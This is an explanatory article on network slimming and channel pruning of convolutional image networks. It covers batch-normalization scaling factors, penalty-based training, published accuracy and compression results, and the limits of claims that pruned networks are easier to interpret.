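# Network Slimming and Channel Pruning: Compact Convolutional Networks and What They Explain

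## Channels, batch normalization and pruning

Channel pruning makes an image-recognition network smaller by removing whole feature detectors, or channels. These networks are convolutional neural networks, which turn an image into a class label such as "tiger cat" through a stack of layers. Each layer measures how strongly a set of learned patterns appears at every place in its input. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) report in *Pruning by Explaining* that VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has about 138 million parameters, takes up more than 500 MB of storage, and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations (FLOPs) to classify a single image. Most pruning research aims to reduce these requirements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) proposed one such method, network slimming, in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*. It chooses which channels to remove using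 a multiplier that the network learns for each channel anyway.

Pruning might also make a network easier to understand. If the network classifies as well as before without two thirds of its detectors, the remaining third may be the features that matter, and a shorter list should be easier to examine. Whether these inferences hold depends on exactly what pruning removes and what it leaves.

### How a convolutional layer works

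A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer turns its input channels into new channels using filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. A filter might cover 3 by 3 positions, and it is deep enough to span every input channel. The layer places the filter over one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by one position and repeats the calculation until it has covered the input. The sums form a new grid, with high values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. This grid is one output channel, also called a feature map, so a layer with 64 filters outputs 64 channels. Researchers who study what pattern a single channel responds to call that channel a unit.

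Ignoring biases, a convolutional layer with 3 input channels and 4 filters of size 3 × 3 has 108 weights, because each filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The layer outputs 4 channels, one per filter. If a second layer applies 5 filters of size 3 × 3 to those channels, each filter has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 weights. The second layer then has 180 weights, and the two layers together have 288.

Removing one of the 4 middle channels also removes the filter that produced it, which has 27 weights. Each of the 5 filters in the second layer then loses its 3 × 3 slice for that channel, because the slice no longer has any input, and this removes another 5 × 9 = 45 weights. The two layers keep 216 weights, a quarter fewer than before, and are still ordinary layers, only narrower. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) give the general rule in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*. A layer with $n_{in}$ input channels,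 $n_{out}$ filters of size $k \times k$ and output grids of size $h \times w$ takes $n_{out}\, n_{in}\, k^2\, h\, w$ operations, and pruning $m$ of its filters saves a fraction $m/n_{out}$ of the operations in that layer and in the next.

Keeping track of channels is harder in residual networks (ResNets), where a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, channel by channel. A channel at the end of such a block can be removed only if the matching channel on the shortcut is removed too. Li and colleagues therefore prune the first layer of a block freely, but remove the same channels from its last layer as from the shortcut.

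### Batch normalization and ReLU

Many networks insert two more steps after each convolution. One is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. In their main test a classifier with batch normalization and a few changes to its training matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. For each value $z$ in a channel the layer computes

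$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat z + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that channel over all positions in all images of the current training batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The scaling factor $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are learned parameters, one pair per channel. Since $\hat z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the channel's output has mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$. After training, averages over many batches replace $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so the result for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch, and the step reduces to one multiplication and one addition per value.

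The next step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Ioffe and Szegedy place batch normalization before ReLU, so the shift $\beta$ affects how much of a channel gets through. If $\beta$ is strongly negative, most of the channel's values fall below zero, and the next layer receives mostly zeros from that channel.

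### Removing weights and removing channels

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and keeps every channel. In the two-layer example, it could also reach 216 weights by zeroing 72 scattered ones, but the first layer would still output 4 channels.

This greatly reduces storage. *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work by Han and colleagues that cut the parameters of AlexNet, an older image classifier, ninefold and those of VGG-16 thirteenfold. Most of the saving came from the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Li and colleagues point out that in VGG-16 these layers hold 90% of the parameters but account for less than 1% of the operations. Memory use at run time hardly falls because the channels take up most of that memory and remain as dense as before, as Liu and colleagues note.

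The two approaches differ most in speed. Wen and colleagues trained AlexNet with a penalty on single weights and, separately, with a penalty on groups of weights, and compared them at about the same error on the ImageNet photo collection (44.7%, two points worse than the unpenalized network). With the single-weight penalty, more than 90% of the weights were zero in four of the five convolutional layers. Those five layers ran on average 3.0 times as fast as without pruning on a CPU, but only 0.9 times as fast on a GPU. With the group penalty, they ran 5.1 times as fast on a CPU and 3.1 times as fast on a GPU. When Wen and colleagues allowed no loss of accuracy, the speedup from group penalties fell to about 1.4 times. These measurements used the libraries and chips of 2016, and the groups were partly whole filters and partly single weight positions shared by all filters of a layer, so the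 results support structured pruning in general and channel pruning only in part. They still have a fairly general explanation, which is that a processor multiplies small dense blocks of numbers efficiently but gains little from irregularly placed zeros.

Weight pruning and channel pruning also leave different networks to inspect. Weight pruning usually keeps all the units but gives each one fewer incoming connections. A unit disappears only if every weight in its filter falls below the threshold. Channel pruning leaves fewer units, each of which still draws on all the remaining channels in the layer below. Either could count as a simpler network, but a result about networks with sparse connections does not automatically carry over to networks with few units, and much of the research on pruning and interpretability concerns sparse connections.

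### Criteria for what to remove

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero. *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989) instead uses second derivatives of the training error to estimate how much the error would rise without a given weight. A small weight can matter a good deal if the error curves steeply around it. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) uses the complete set of second derivatives, and reported that magnitude rules and Optimal Brain Damage both often remove the wrong weights. These calculations take a lot of computation in large networks. By 2016 many researchers had returned to using magnitudes, but some now applied them to whole filters. Li and colleagues ranked the filters of a trained network by the size of their weights, while Wen and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushes entire groups of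 weights to zero.

Li and colleagues score each filter by its $\ell_1$-norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. They sort the filters of a layer by this score, delete the $m$ smallest along with their channels and the matching slices in the next layer, and copy the remaining weights into a narrower network. They then fine-tune this network, training it further to recover accuracy. Some layers tolerate more pruning than others, so they first prune each layer alone to see how much accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, pruning removed 64% of VGG-16's parameters and 34% of its operations, and its error fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. A 110-layer ResNet lost 39% of its operations, and its error rose from 6.47% to 6.70%. Li and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point during retraining, so the small improvement for VGG-16 is probably not meaningful.

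The reasoning behind the score is that filters with small weights tend to produce weak channels. This is doubtful in a network with batch normalization, such as Li and colleagues' VGG-16. Doubling every weight in a filter also doubles the mean and standard deviation of its channel, so the normalization cancels the change (apart from the effect of the tiny $\epsilon$). Ioffe and Szegedy point out this invariance as an advantage for training. The strength of the normalized channel then depends on $\gamma$ and $\beta$, not on the filter's norm. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, deleting the smallest filters worked better than deleting random ones or the largest ones, so the norm seems to carry some information about importance, though perhaps not for the reason they gave.

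The group penalty of Wen and colleagues, known as group Lasso, adds to the training loss the term

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}\, ,$$

where each group $g$ holds the weights of one structure, such as a filter, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The square root is what makes whole groups vanish. If the penalty were the plain sum of squares, its pull on a group would fade as the group shrank, and the weights would end up small but seldom at zero. With the root, the pull keeps the same strength all the way down, so a group that contributes too little to accuracy goes to zero as a whole. Some versions, such as the one in *ℓ0 Regularized Structured Sparsity Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), also multiply each group's term by the square root of its size so that large and small groups count alike. Filters are only one place to put a penalty. The survey *Structured Pruning for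 Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) lists two others: the parameters of batch normalization, which is where network slimming puts it, and extra gates that someone adds to the network for the purpose.

### Attribution maps and faithfulness

Besides inspecting its units, researchers can study a network by identifying which parts of an image produced a single prediction. An attribution map does this by giving every pixel or region a score. Three methods for computing these maps recur in work on pruned networks.

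The oldest of the three is the plain gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and use its absolute value (the largest over the three colours) as the pixel's brightness in the map. Where the map is bright, a small change to the pixel would alter the class score a lot.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, repairs a defect in this. Their example is a network with one input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$: between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but at $x=2$ the function is flat and the gradient gives the input no credit at all. So they start from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image $x$:

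$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, this gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each channel $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes the map $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The map is coarse (14 × 14 cells for VGG-16). Because it is a sum over channels, pruning a channel from that layer removes a term from the explanation.

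A map can look sensible and still be wrong about the network. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network used to make its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short of the full model loses something.

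Researchers disagree about how to measure that degree. Selvaraju and colleagues mask patches of an image, record how much the class score changes, and check whether the map is bright in the same places. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the plain gradient) but still weak. Sundararajan and colleagues object to all tests of this kind because a picture with altered pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty network. Pruning makes this problem worse, because a map may change after pruning either because the network now uses other pixels or because the map was a poor guide to begin with.

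### Two claims about pruned networks

In their smallest experiment, Wen and colleagues applied their penalty on filters and channels to LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Five of the 20 filters in its first layer remained, and the error fell from 0.9% to 0.8%. Wen and colleagues describe the five as detectors of stroke patterns, smoother and more natural than the "random and blurry" filters of the original network, and say they are sufficient for the task. People make both of these claims for pruned networks as objects of study.

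The claim that **a smaller network is easier to read** is older than that. Hassibi and Stork had already named rule extraction among the possible benefits of pruning. Five filters are quicker to look at than twenty, but a unit in a narrow network may have to respond to several unrelated patterns that separate units used to handle, which makes it harder to describe. The people who trained the LeNet filters thought they looked natural, but that is an impression of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about models that supposedly explain themselves applies here too, because a simple design does not establish that a network is readable, and readability still has to be verified.

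The other claim is that **what survives pruning is what matters**. The field's vocabulary implies this, as LeCun and colleagues remove "unimportant" weights and Liu and colleagues "insignificant" channels. Yeom and colleagues apply the idea in reverse, using an attribution method to score how much each filter contributes and then deleting the lowest-scoring ones. The claim is plainly true in some cases. Wen and colleagues found that 4 first-layer filters of an unpenalized CIFAR-10 network were entirely zero, so those filters contributed nothing. The LeNet result is harder to interpret because training under the penalty changed the five surviving filters as well as removing the other fifteen. It shows that a network can classify digits with five first-layer filters, but not which of the original twenty the original network relied on.

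## How network slimming works and what it saved

Removing a channel does little harm if nearly all the weights leading into it, or nearly all those leading out, are close to zero. Liu and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such channels. They cite an earlier finding that pruning channels from normally trained ResNets saves only about 10% of the parameters before accuracy falls. The group penalty of Wen and colleagues prepares channels for removal during training, but it has to act on every weight of every filter. Network slimming penalizes only one number per channel, the scaling factor γ that batch normalization already provides.

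### Training with the penalty

The network trains on the loss

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)} l\big(f(x,W),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_{\gamma \in \Gamma} |\gamma| .$$

The first sum is the usual classification loss over training images $x$ with labels $y$, where $W$ stands for the network's weights. The second sum runs over Γ, the set of all scaling factors in the network, and λ sets how strongly their size is penalized relative to the classification loss.

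The function |γ| has a corner at zero and therefore no derivative there. Liu and colleagues use subgradient descent, which takes the ordinary derivative everywhere else and any slope between −1 and 1 at the corner. With learning rate η, each step changes a scaling factor by

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta \left( \frac{\partial l}{\partial \gamma} + \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}(\gamma) \right).$$

As with the group penalty, the pull toward zero does not weaken as γ shrinks. A factor stays large only if shrinking it would raise the classification loss by more than it would lower the penalty.

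A rough calculation shows how strong this pull is. Liu and colleagues start every γ at 0.5, which gave their unpenalized networks better accuracy than the usual 1. The learning rate starts at 0.1, and a momentum of 0.9 eventually makes the steps from a constant gradient ten times larger. At λ = 10⁻⁴, the penalty alone would bring a factor from 0.5 to zero in about 5,000 steps. With batches of 64, that is between six and seven passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At λ = 10⁻⁵ it would take about 64 passes, but the learning rate stays at 0.1 for the first 80 of the 160 passes, so even the weaker setting leaves enough time for a useless channel's factor to reach zero.

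Liu and colleagues tested λ values of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images. They chose 10⁻⁴ for VGGNet and 10⁻⁵ for ResNet-164 and DenseNet-40 (a 40-layer network in which each layer receives the channels of many earlier ones). In a VGGNet trained without the penalty, the scaling factors are spread out fairly evenly, but at λ = 10⁻⁴ almost all of them are close to zero.

The scaling factors usually get close to zero without reaching it, because a subgradient step can overshoot zero and the next step then comes back from the other side. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) therefore follows each round of gradient descent with soft thresholding, which moves every factor toward zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it would cross. The original method instead leaves many tiny factors and chooses a cut-off afterwards.

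Network slimming uses γ rather than a new multiplier because the filter's weights cannot compensate for a small γ. Normalization has already fixed the channel's spread at 1, although the next layer's weights can still compensate. Without batch normalization, a multiplier of 0.1 with weights ten times as large gives the same channel output as a multiplier of 1, so a small multiplier need not mean a weak channel. If a new multiplier comes just before batch normalization, the normalization cancels it. If it comes just after, each channel has two scaling factors in a row.

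### From a threshold to a narrower network

After training, the method ranks the scaling factors of all layers in a single list and removes the channels below a chosen percentile. VGGNet has 5,504 channels, so pruning 70% removes about 3,850 of them. Li and colleagues instead set the share to prune for each group of layers by hand. The single threshold is simpler, but it can empty a layer. This happened to Liu and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so they instead pruned 80% of the neurons in each of the two hidden layers.

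As in Li and colleagues' method, network slimming then copies the weights of the remaining channels into a narrower network and fine-tunes it. On CIFAR, fine-tuning repeats the original schedule of 160 passes, so a slimmed network gets twice as much training as its baseline.

Fine-tuning can restore the accuracy lost when channels are pruned. Ecosyste.ms' *Network Slimming (Pytorch)* reproduces the documentation of the official PyTorch code, which gives the accuracy at every stage. On CIFAR-10, VGGNet's test accuracy was 93.30% after penalized training, 32.54% immediately after losing 70% of its channels, and 93.78% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, removing half the channels reduced accuracy from 72.05% to 5.31%, and fine-tuning raised it to 73.32%. DenseNet-40, however, lost 40% of its channels on CIFAR-10 and went from 94.17% to 94.16% without any fine-tuning.

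Results from an independent version of the code, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *pytorch-slimming*, show more precisely where VGGNet's accuracy drops. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was 93.77% with all channels, 93.40% with half removed, 37.83% with 60% removed and 10.00% with 70% removed, which is chance level for ten classes. Half of the channels can therefore be called "insignificant", since removing them hardly changes accuracy. The next fifth contributed something, either a signal or the constant shift β, which is removed along with the channel. The final network classifies well because fine-tuning adapted the remaining channels to work without the others, so its accuracy does not prove that the remaining channels were sufficient before fine-tuning.

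### Shortcuts and the channel selection layer

In VGGNet, each channel feeds only the next layer. The ResNet and DenseNet that Liu and colleagues used are harder to prune because several later layers take the same channel as input, and each block normalizes its input before the convolution. A small γ in these networks means that one layer makes little use of a channel, but another layer may still depend on it.

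Liu and colleagues solve this by pruning the inputs to layers. They insert a channel selection layer that passes on only some of the channels. In the official PyTorch code, this layer is a list with a one for each channel, and pruning changes some of the ones to zeros. The next convolution then needs weights only for the channels it receives. The shared channels remain available to other layers. In these networks, "40% of channels pruned" therefore partly counts connections between a layer and a channel, and a feature absent from one layer's input may still exist in the network.

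### Savings on CIFAR

The main results of Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 compare slimmed and fine-tuned networks with the same architectures trained normally.

| Network | Channels pruned | Test error, baseline | Test error, slimmed | Parameters removed | FLOPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet | 70% | 6.34% | 6.20% | 88.5% | 51.0% |
| DenseNet-40 | 40% | 6.11% | 5.19% | 35.7% | 28.4% |
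| DenseNet-40 | 70% | 6.11% | 5.65% | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 40% | 5.42% | 5.08% | 14.9% | 23.7% |
| ResNet-164 | 60% | 5.42% | 5.27% | 35.2% | 44.9% |

Network slimming removes far fewer parameters from ResNet-164 than from VGGNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that ResNet-164's blocks, which squeeze their input through a narrow layer, already select channels. The shortcut probably also limits pruning, because the last convolution of each block must still produce every channel that the shortcut carries.

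Every slimmed network in the table has a lower error than its baseline, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to a regularizing effect of the penalty. The evidence for an improvement is thin. Most of the gains are smaller than the variation between random seeds, which is up to about half a point on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, according to the official PyTorch documentation. For VGGNet with 70% of its channels pruned, the error went from 6.23% to 6.22% in the official PyTorch code, from 6.38% to 6.44% in the independent version, and from 6.40% to 6.26% in NNI, a toolkit for compressing networks. The largest gain in the table, almost a full point for DenseNet-40, shrank to about 0.2 points in the official PyTorch code. ResNet-164 with 60% pruned did worse there than its baseline, at 6.19% against 5.25%. These repetitions do support the finding that VGGNet can lose nearly nine tenths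 of its parameters with no measurable loss of accuracy.

On CIFAR-100 the savings were somewhat smaller. Pruning half of VGGNet's channels removed 75.1% of its parameters and 37.1% of its FLOPs, and its error fell from 26.74% to 26.52%. With 60% of their channels pruned, ResNet-164 and DenseNet-40 had error rates 0.54 and 0.36 percentage points above their baselines.

Liu and colleagues also timed the 70%-pruned VGGNet on a GeForce 1080 graphics card, using ordinary software. A batch of 64 images took 0.005 seconds instead of 0.009, which roughly matches the halved FLOPs, although the times are rounded to the millisecond, so the actual saving could be anywhere between 35% and 53%. Memory use fell less, from 697 MB to 499 MB. Most of the channels that slimming removed were in the deeper layers, where the grids are small and take up little memory.

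To compare slimming with the older filter-norm criterion, they also pruned the same VGGNet by filter norm, closely following Li and colleagues' layer-by-layer strategy. With 88.5% of the parameters removed, the error was 6.88% for the filter norm and 6.20% for slimming. On CIFAR-100, with about three quarters removed, the errors were 28.36% and 26.52%. These differences are larger than the usual variation between seeds, but they do not show that γ itself is the better score, because slimming also trains under a penalty before pruning and uses one threshold to set how much each layer loses, while Li and colleagues' method starts from a normally trained network. The test also compressed the network much further than Li and colleagues had. On MNIST, slimming had an error of 1.49% after removing 84.4% of the parameters, close to the 1.53% for Wen and colleagues' group penalty after removing 83.5%.

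### Repeated passes

A slimmed network is still an ordinary network, so it can be slimmed again. Liu and colleagues ran six passes on VGGNet, each with the threshold at 50%, and let no layer lose more than half of its channels in one pass. Without that limit, a pass might remove a whole layer, and VGGNet has no shortcut connection to carry the signal past the gap. The CIFAR-10 results for each pass follow.

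| Pass | Share of parameters left | Share of FLOPs left | Error after penalized training | Error after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 61.4% | 6.38% | 6.51% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 47.3% | 6.23% | 6.11% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 36.9% | 5.87% | 6.10% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 22.8% | 6.19% | 6.59% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 11.3% | 5.96% | 7.73% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 7.79% | 9.70% |

The shares in each row describe the network at the end of that pass, which then enters the next one. The best-known claim for network slimming, a model 20 times smaller that needs a fifth of the operations, comes from the network after the fourth pass. That network has 4.4% of the original parameters and needs 22.8% of the FLOPs, so it is about 23 times smaller and uses 4.4 times fewer FLOPs. Its error was 6.59%, slightly worse than the baseline's 6.34%, and fell to 5.96% after another round of training under the penalty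 in the fifth pass. The claim of equal accuracy at this size therefore depends on that extra training.

Pruning reached its limit earlier on CIFAR-100, the harder task. The error was still 26.52% after two passes, then rose to 29.08% after the third and 46.73% after the sixth. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because CIFAR-100 has more classes.

### The ImageNet result

The ImageNet experiment used VGG-A, a network with eight convolutional and three fully connected layers. The pruned network was fine-tuned for only five passes through the training data because time was short. Pruning half of all channels, with each neuron in the fully connected layers counted as a channel, cut the parameters by 82.5%, from 132.9 million to 23.2 million. The error barely changed (36.66% against 36.69%), but FLOPs fell by only 30.4%.

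The two savings differ because the threshold removed 5,094 of the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers but only 378 of the 2,752 convolutional channels. As in VGG-16, the fully connected layers hold most of the weights but account for little of the arithmetic. The first fully connected layer in VGG-A has about 103 million weights, because each of its 4,096 neurons takes 25,088 inputs, but it uses each weight only once per image.

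The "50% pruned" figure overstates how much the list of visual features shrank. The network kept 2,374 of its convolutional channels (86%), and almost everything it lost came after the stage where channels still correspond to places in the image. A pruning percentage shows how many features were removed only if the layers it covers are also given.

### Slimming as feature selection

Liu and colleagues describe the penalty's effect as feature selection in the network's intermediate layers. The term comes from statistics, where the same penalty on absolute values, applied to a regression, reduces the coefficients of some variables to zero and so selects the others. As evidence, they show the scaling factors of VGGNet's eleventh convolutional layer during training. The factors all start out equal, then some grow while others shrink. By the end, the picture is dark except for a few bright lines,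 which represent the large factors.

The comparison with regression is only partly accurate. A variable such as age or income keeps the same meaning throughout selection, whereas a channel's meaning can change because its filter is still learning. A channel whose factor shrinks early also has less influence on the loss and less chance to become useful. If two filters begin to learn similar patterns, small differences in their random starting weights could decide which one survives. A channel's selection therefore shows that the network came to rely on it under the penalty, which is a weaker claim than saying that the task requires its feature.

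Liu and colleagues measured error, size, operations, time and memory, and plotted scaling factors. They did not test interpretability, and did not examine what patterns the surviving channels respond to or whether people find the slimmed network easier to understand.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Pruning by γ is still used regularly, especially for object detectors that run on small devices. Many of these are YOLO models, fast networks that draw boxes around objects and usually contain batch normalization. In 2025 *AITP-YOLO* applied slimming with its original loss to a network that detects ripe tomatoes, and *LSR-YOLO* used the same sequence of sparse training, pruning and fine-tuning to detect goods on shop shelves. *PKD-YOLOv8*, which detects pests on rapeseed, scores each channel by dividing its γ by the sum of the factors. *Automatic root measurement* penalizes γ in a network that outlines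 pea roots. *Efficient Object Detection of Marine Debris using Pruned YOLO Model* (2025) cites the twentyfold reduction as a reason to try the method on YOLOv4, although that figure came from repeatedly slimming a classifier of tiny photographs.

Several of these projects change the method. *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025) raises the penalty gradually during training to avoid sudden drops in detection accuracy. *MCP-YOLO*, which inspects power-line insulators from drones, combines slimming with a group penalty. *Advancing precision agriculture with deep learning enhanced SIS-YOLOv8 for Solanaceae crop monitoring* trains with a penalty on γ for 500 passes, then prunes with DepGraph, a tool that identifies which layers must lose channels together. *A Lightweight Model for Hot-Rolled Steel Strip Surface Defect Recognition* applies slimming to a variant of EfficientNet-B0, an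 image classifier, after removing the blocks that reweight its channels for each image, partly because pruning would disturb them.

These examples show that network slimming is still used, but not what share of pruning it accounts for, and comparable projects use other methods. *MRS-YOLO Railroad Transmission Line Foreign Object Detection Based on Improved YOLO11* (2025) and *YOLOv8n-DSLW*, a strawberry disease detector, both use LAMP, which scores each weight by its size relative to others in its layer. In *Accuracy-Constrained CNN Pruning for Efficient and Reliable EEG-Based Seizure Detection*, Harshit and Mounvik (2025) ranked filters by the sum of their absolute weights, even though their network had batch normalization.

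In research on pruning methods, slimming is now mainly a reference point. *A Benchmark Study of Neural Network Compression Methods for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Shi, 2026) includes it among four classic filter-pruning methods for satellite and aerial images with many colour bands. *SoU-RHS* (2026) restates slimming's loss alongside the group penalty as one of the standard non-Bayesian approaches. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) compares a new method with about a dozen others, but not with slimming.

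*Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (Sadaqa and Liu, 2025) compares γ with three other pruning criteria on ResNet-56 and CIFAR-100. Each criterion was used to prune first channels and then whole blocks of layers. The unpruned network reached 71.28% accuracy. Ranking by γ gave the largest cut in FLOPs, 42%, with an accuracy of 69.68%. Ranking by how varied each channel's output is (the rank of its feature map) kept the best accuracy, 70.67%, with 28% fewer FLOPs. On a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and cameras, the network pruned by weight size gained the most speed, although its FLOPs had fallen by only about 27%. The pruned networks' accuracies differ by less than the 1.5 points by which CIFAR-100 results can vary between seeds. The safer conclusion is that fewer operations do not guarantee a faster network, even when whole channels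 are removed.

### Networks without batch normalization

NNI's version of slimming accepts only batch normalization layers, and the method in its original form has nothing to rank in a network without them. For a convolutional layer that someone trained without batch normalization, *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) offers a conversion. It measures the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel over the training images, before the layer adds its constant $b$. It then drops $b$ and inserts batch normalization with $\gamma = \sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ and $\beta = b + \mu$. For a value $z$ this gives

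$$\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}\;\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b + \mu = z + b ,$$

which is what the layer produced before. Training under the penalty can start from there, with each γ equal to the channel's natural spread instead of a uniform 0.5.

Another option is to add separate factors. *GSA-YOLO* (2026), a detector for X-ray security scans, gives each output channel in six layers of YOLOv8 its own penalized factor. It leaves the penalty off for the first 10 passes and raises it to 10⁻⁴ over the next 40, so that the penalty does not shut channels off before they have learned anything. Liu and colleagues' objection to separate factors still applies, because neighbouring weights or a neighbouring γ can make up for a small factor.

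Newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance for each image across channels. Layer normalization also has a learned scale for each channel, but removing a channel whose scale is zero changes the normalized values of the others. Suppose four channels have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 at some position, and the fourth has a scale of zero, so it passes nothing on. The mean is 4, and the third value becomes −0.28 after normalization. If pruning removes the fourth channel, the mean drops to 2 and the third value becomes 1.22. Batch normalization avoids this problem because it normalizes each channel separately.

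*Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) turns ConvNeXt into a slimmable network, a single network that can run at several widths depending on the device. Despite the similar name, this differs from network slimming and doesn't use scaling factors to select channels. Older slimmable networks needed separate batch normalization for each width. Layer normalization removes that need because it works with any number of channels.

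## When a small scaling factor marks a removable channel

Network slimming deletes the channels with the smallest scaling factors. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Neuron-level Structured Pruning using Polarization Regularizer*, state the reasoning behind this: a channel with a smaller factor has a weaker influence on the network's output. Some algebra is enough to test the claim. Through an outgoing weight $w$, a channel adds to the next layer

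$$w \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma \hat z + \beta) .$$

A large $w$ can make up for a small γ, and a positive β keeps the channel active even when γ is zero. Another channel may also produce the same $\hat z$.

There is still a good case for looking at γ, which Ye and colleagues make in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*. In regression, a small coefficient marks an unimportant variable only if all variables have the same spread, since otherwise the coefficient also depends on the units. Batch normalization gives every channel the same spread, so their scaling factors should be comparable. But the normalization comes before ReLU and the outgoing weights, and both can change how much the channel matters.

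### Rescaling a channel

For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Dividing γ and β by $c$ and multiplying the outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged:

$$(cw)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{c}\,\hat z + \frac{\beta}{c}\right) = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma \hat z + \beta) .$$

Suppose channel A has γ = 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10, while channel B has γ = 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and β is zero in both. A adds $0.1 \times 10 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$ to the next layer, and B adds $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)$. A contributes twice as much, yet slimming prunes it first because its γ is smaller. Rewriting A with γ = 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 leaves the network's function unchanged, but A then ties with B in the pruning order.

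The shift β has to be rescaled along with the scaling factor γ. Ye and colleagues state the rule for γ alone, which is exact only when β is zero. With γ = 1 and β = −0.5, a channel is positive wherever $\hat z$ exceeds 0.5. If only γ drops to 0.1, $\hat z$ has to exceed 5, so the channel is almost never positive. *PruneNet* (2020) rescales both γ and β.

The penalty on γ gives training a reason to move toward cases like A, because halving γ and doubling $w$ halves the penalty at no cost in accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that most training recipes include, works against this. Bui, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Network Slimming with Nonconvex Regularization*, set both penalties to 10⁻⁴ for VGG-19. For a channel with a single outgoing weight and a fixed product $p = \gamma w$, the two penalties together come to

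$$10^{-4}\left(\gamma + \frac{p^2}{2\gamma^2}\right),$$

which is smallest at $\gamma = p^{2/3}$. That gives γ = 1 for A and γ = 0.63 for B, so the channel that contributes more also has the larger factor. At γ = 0.1, A would pay 33 times its minimum penalty. A network trained with weight decay is unlikely to contain a case that extreme.

Milder reversals remain possible because the combined penalty changes little near its minimum. With γ = 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, the penalties are only 5% and 12% above their minimum, and slimming again ranks B higher. Training also may not reach the minimum, because gradient descent is very slow at shifting size between layers, as Ye and colleagues note.

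Weight decay is also less effective when batch normalization follows the next convolution. The normalization cancels any change in the overall size of a filter's weights, so the same output is possible with a larger or smaller weight penalty. It also cancels the effect of shrinking every γ and β in the previous layer by the same proportion. *PruneNet* concludes that normalization nullifies the penalty on γ. It therefore optimizes with batch normalization off and trains only γ, β and the fully connected layers, so that the convolution weights cannot compensate.

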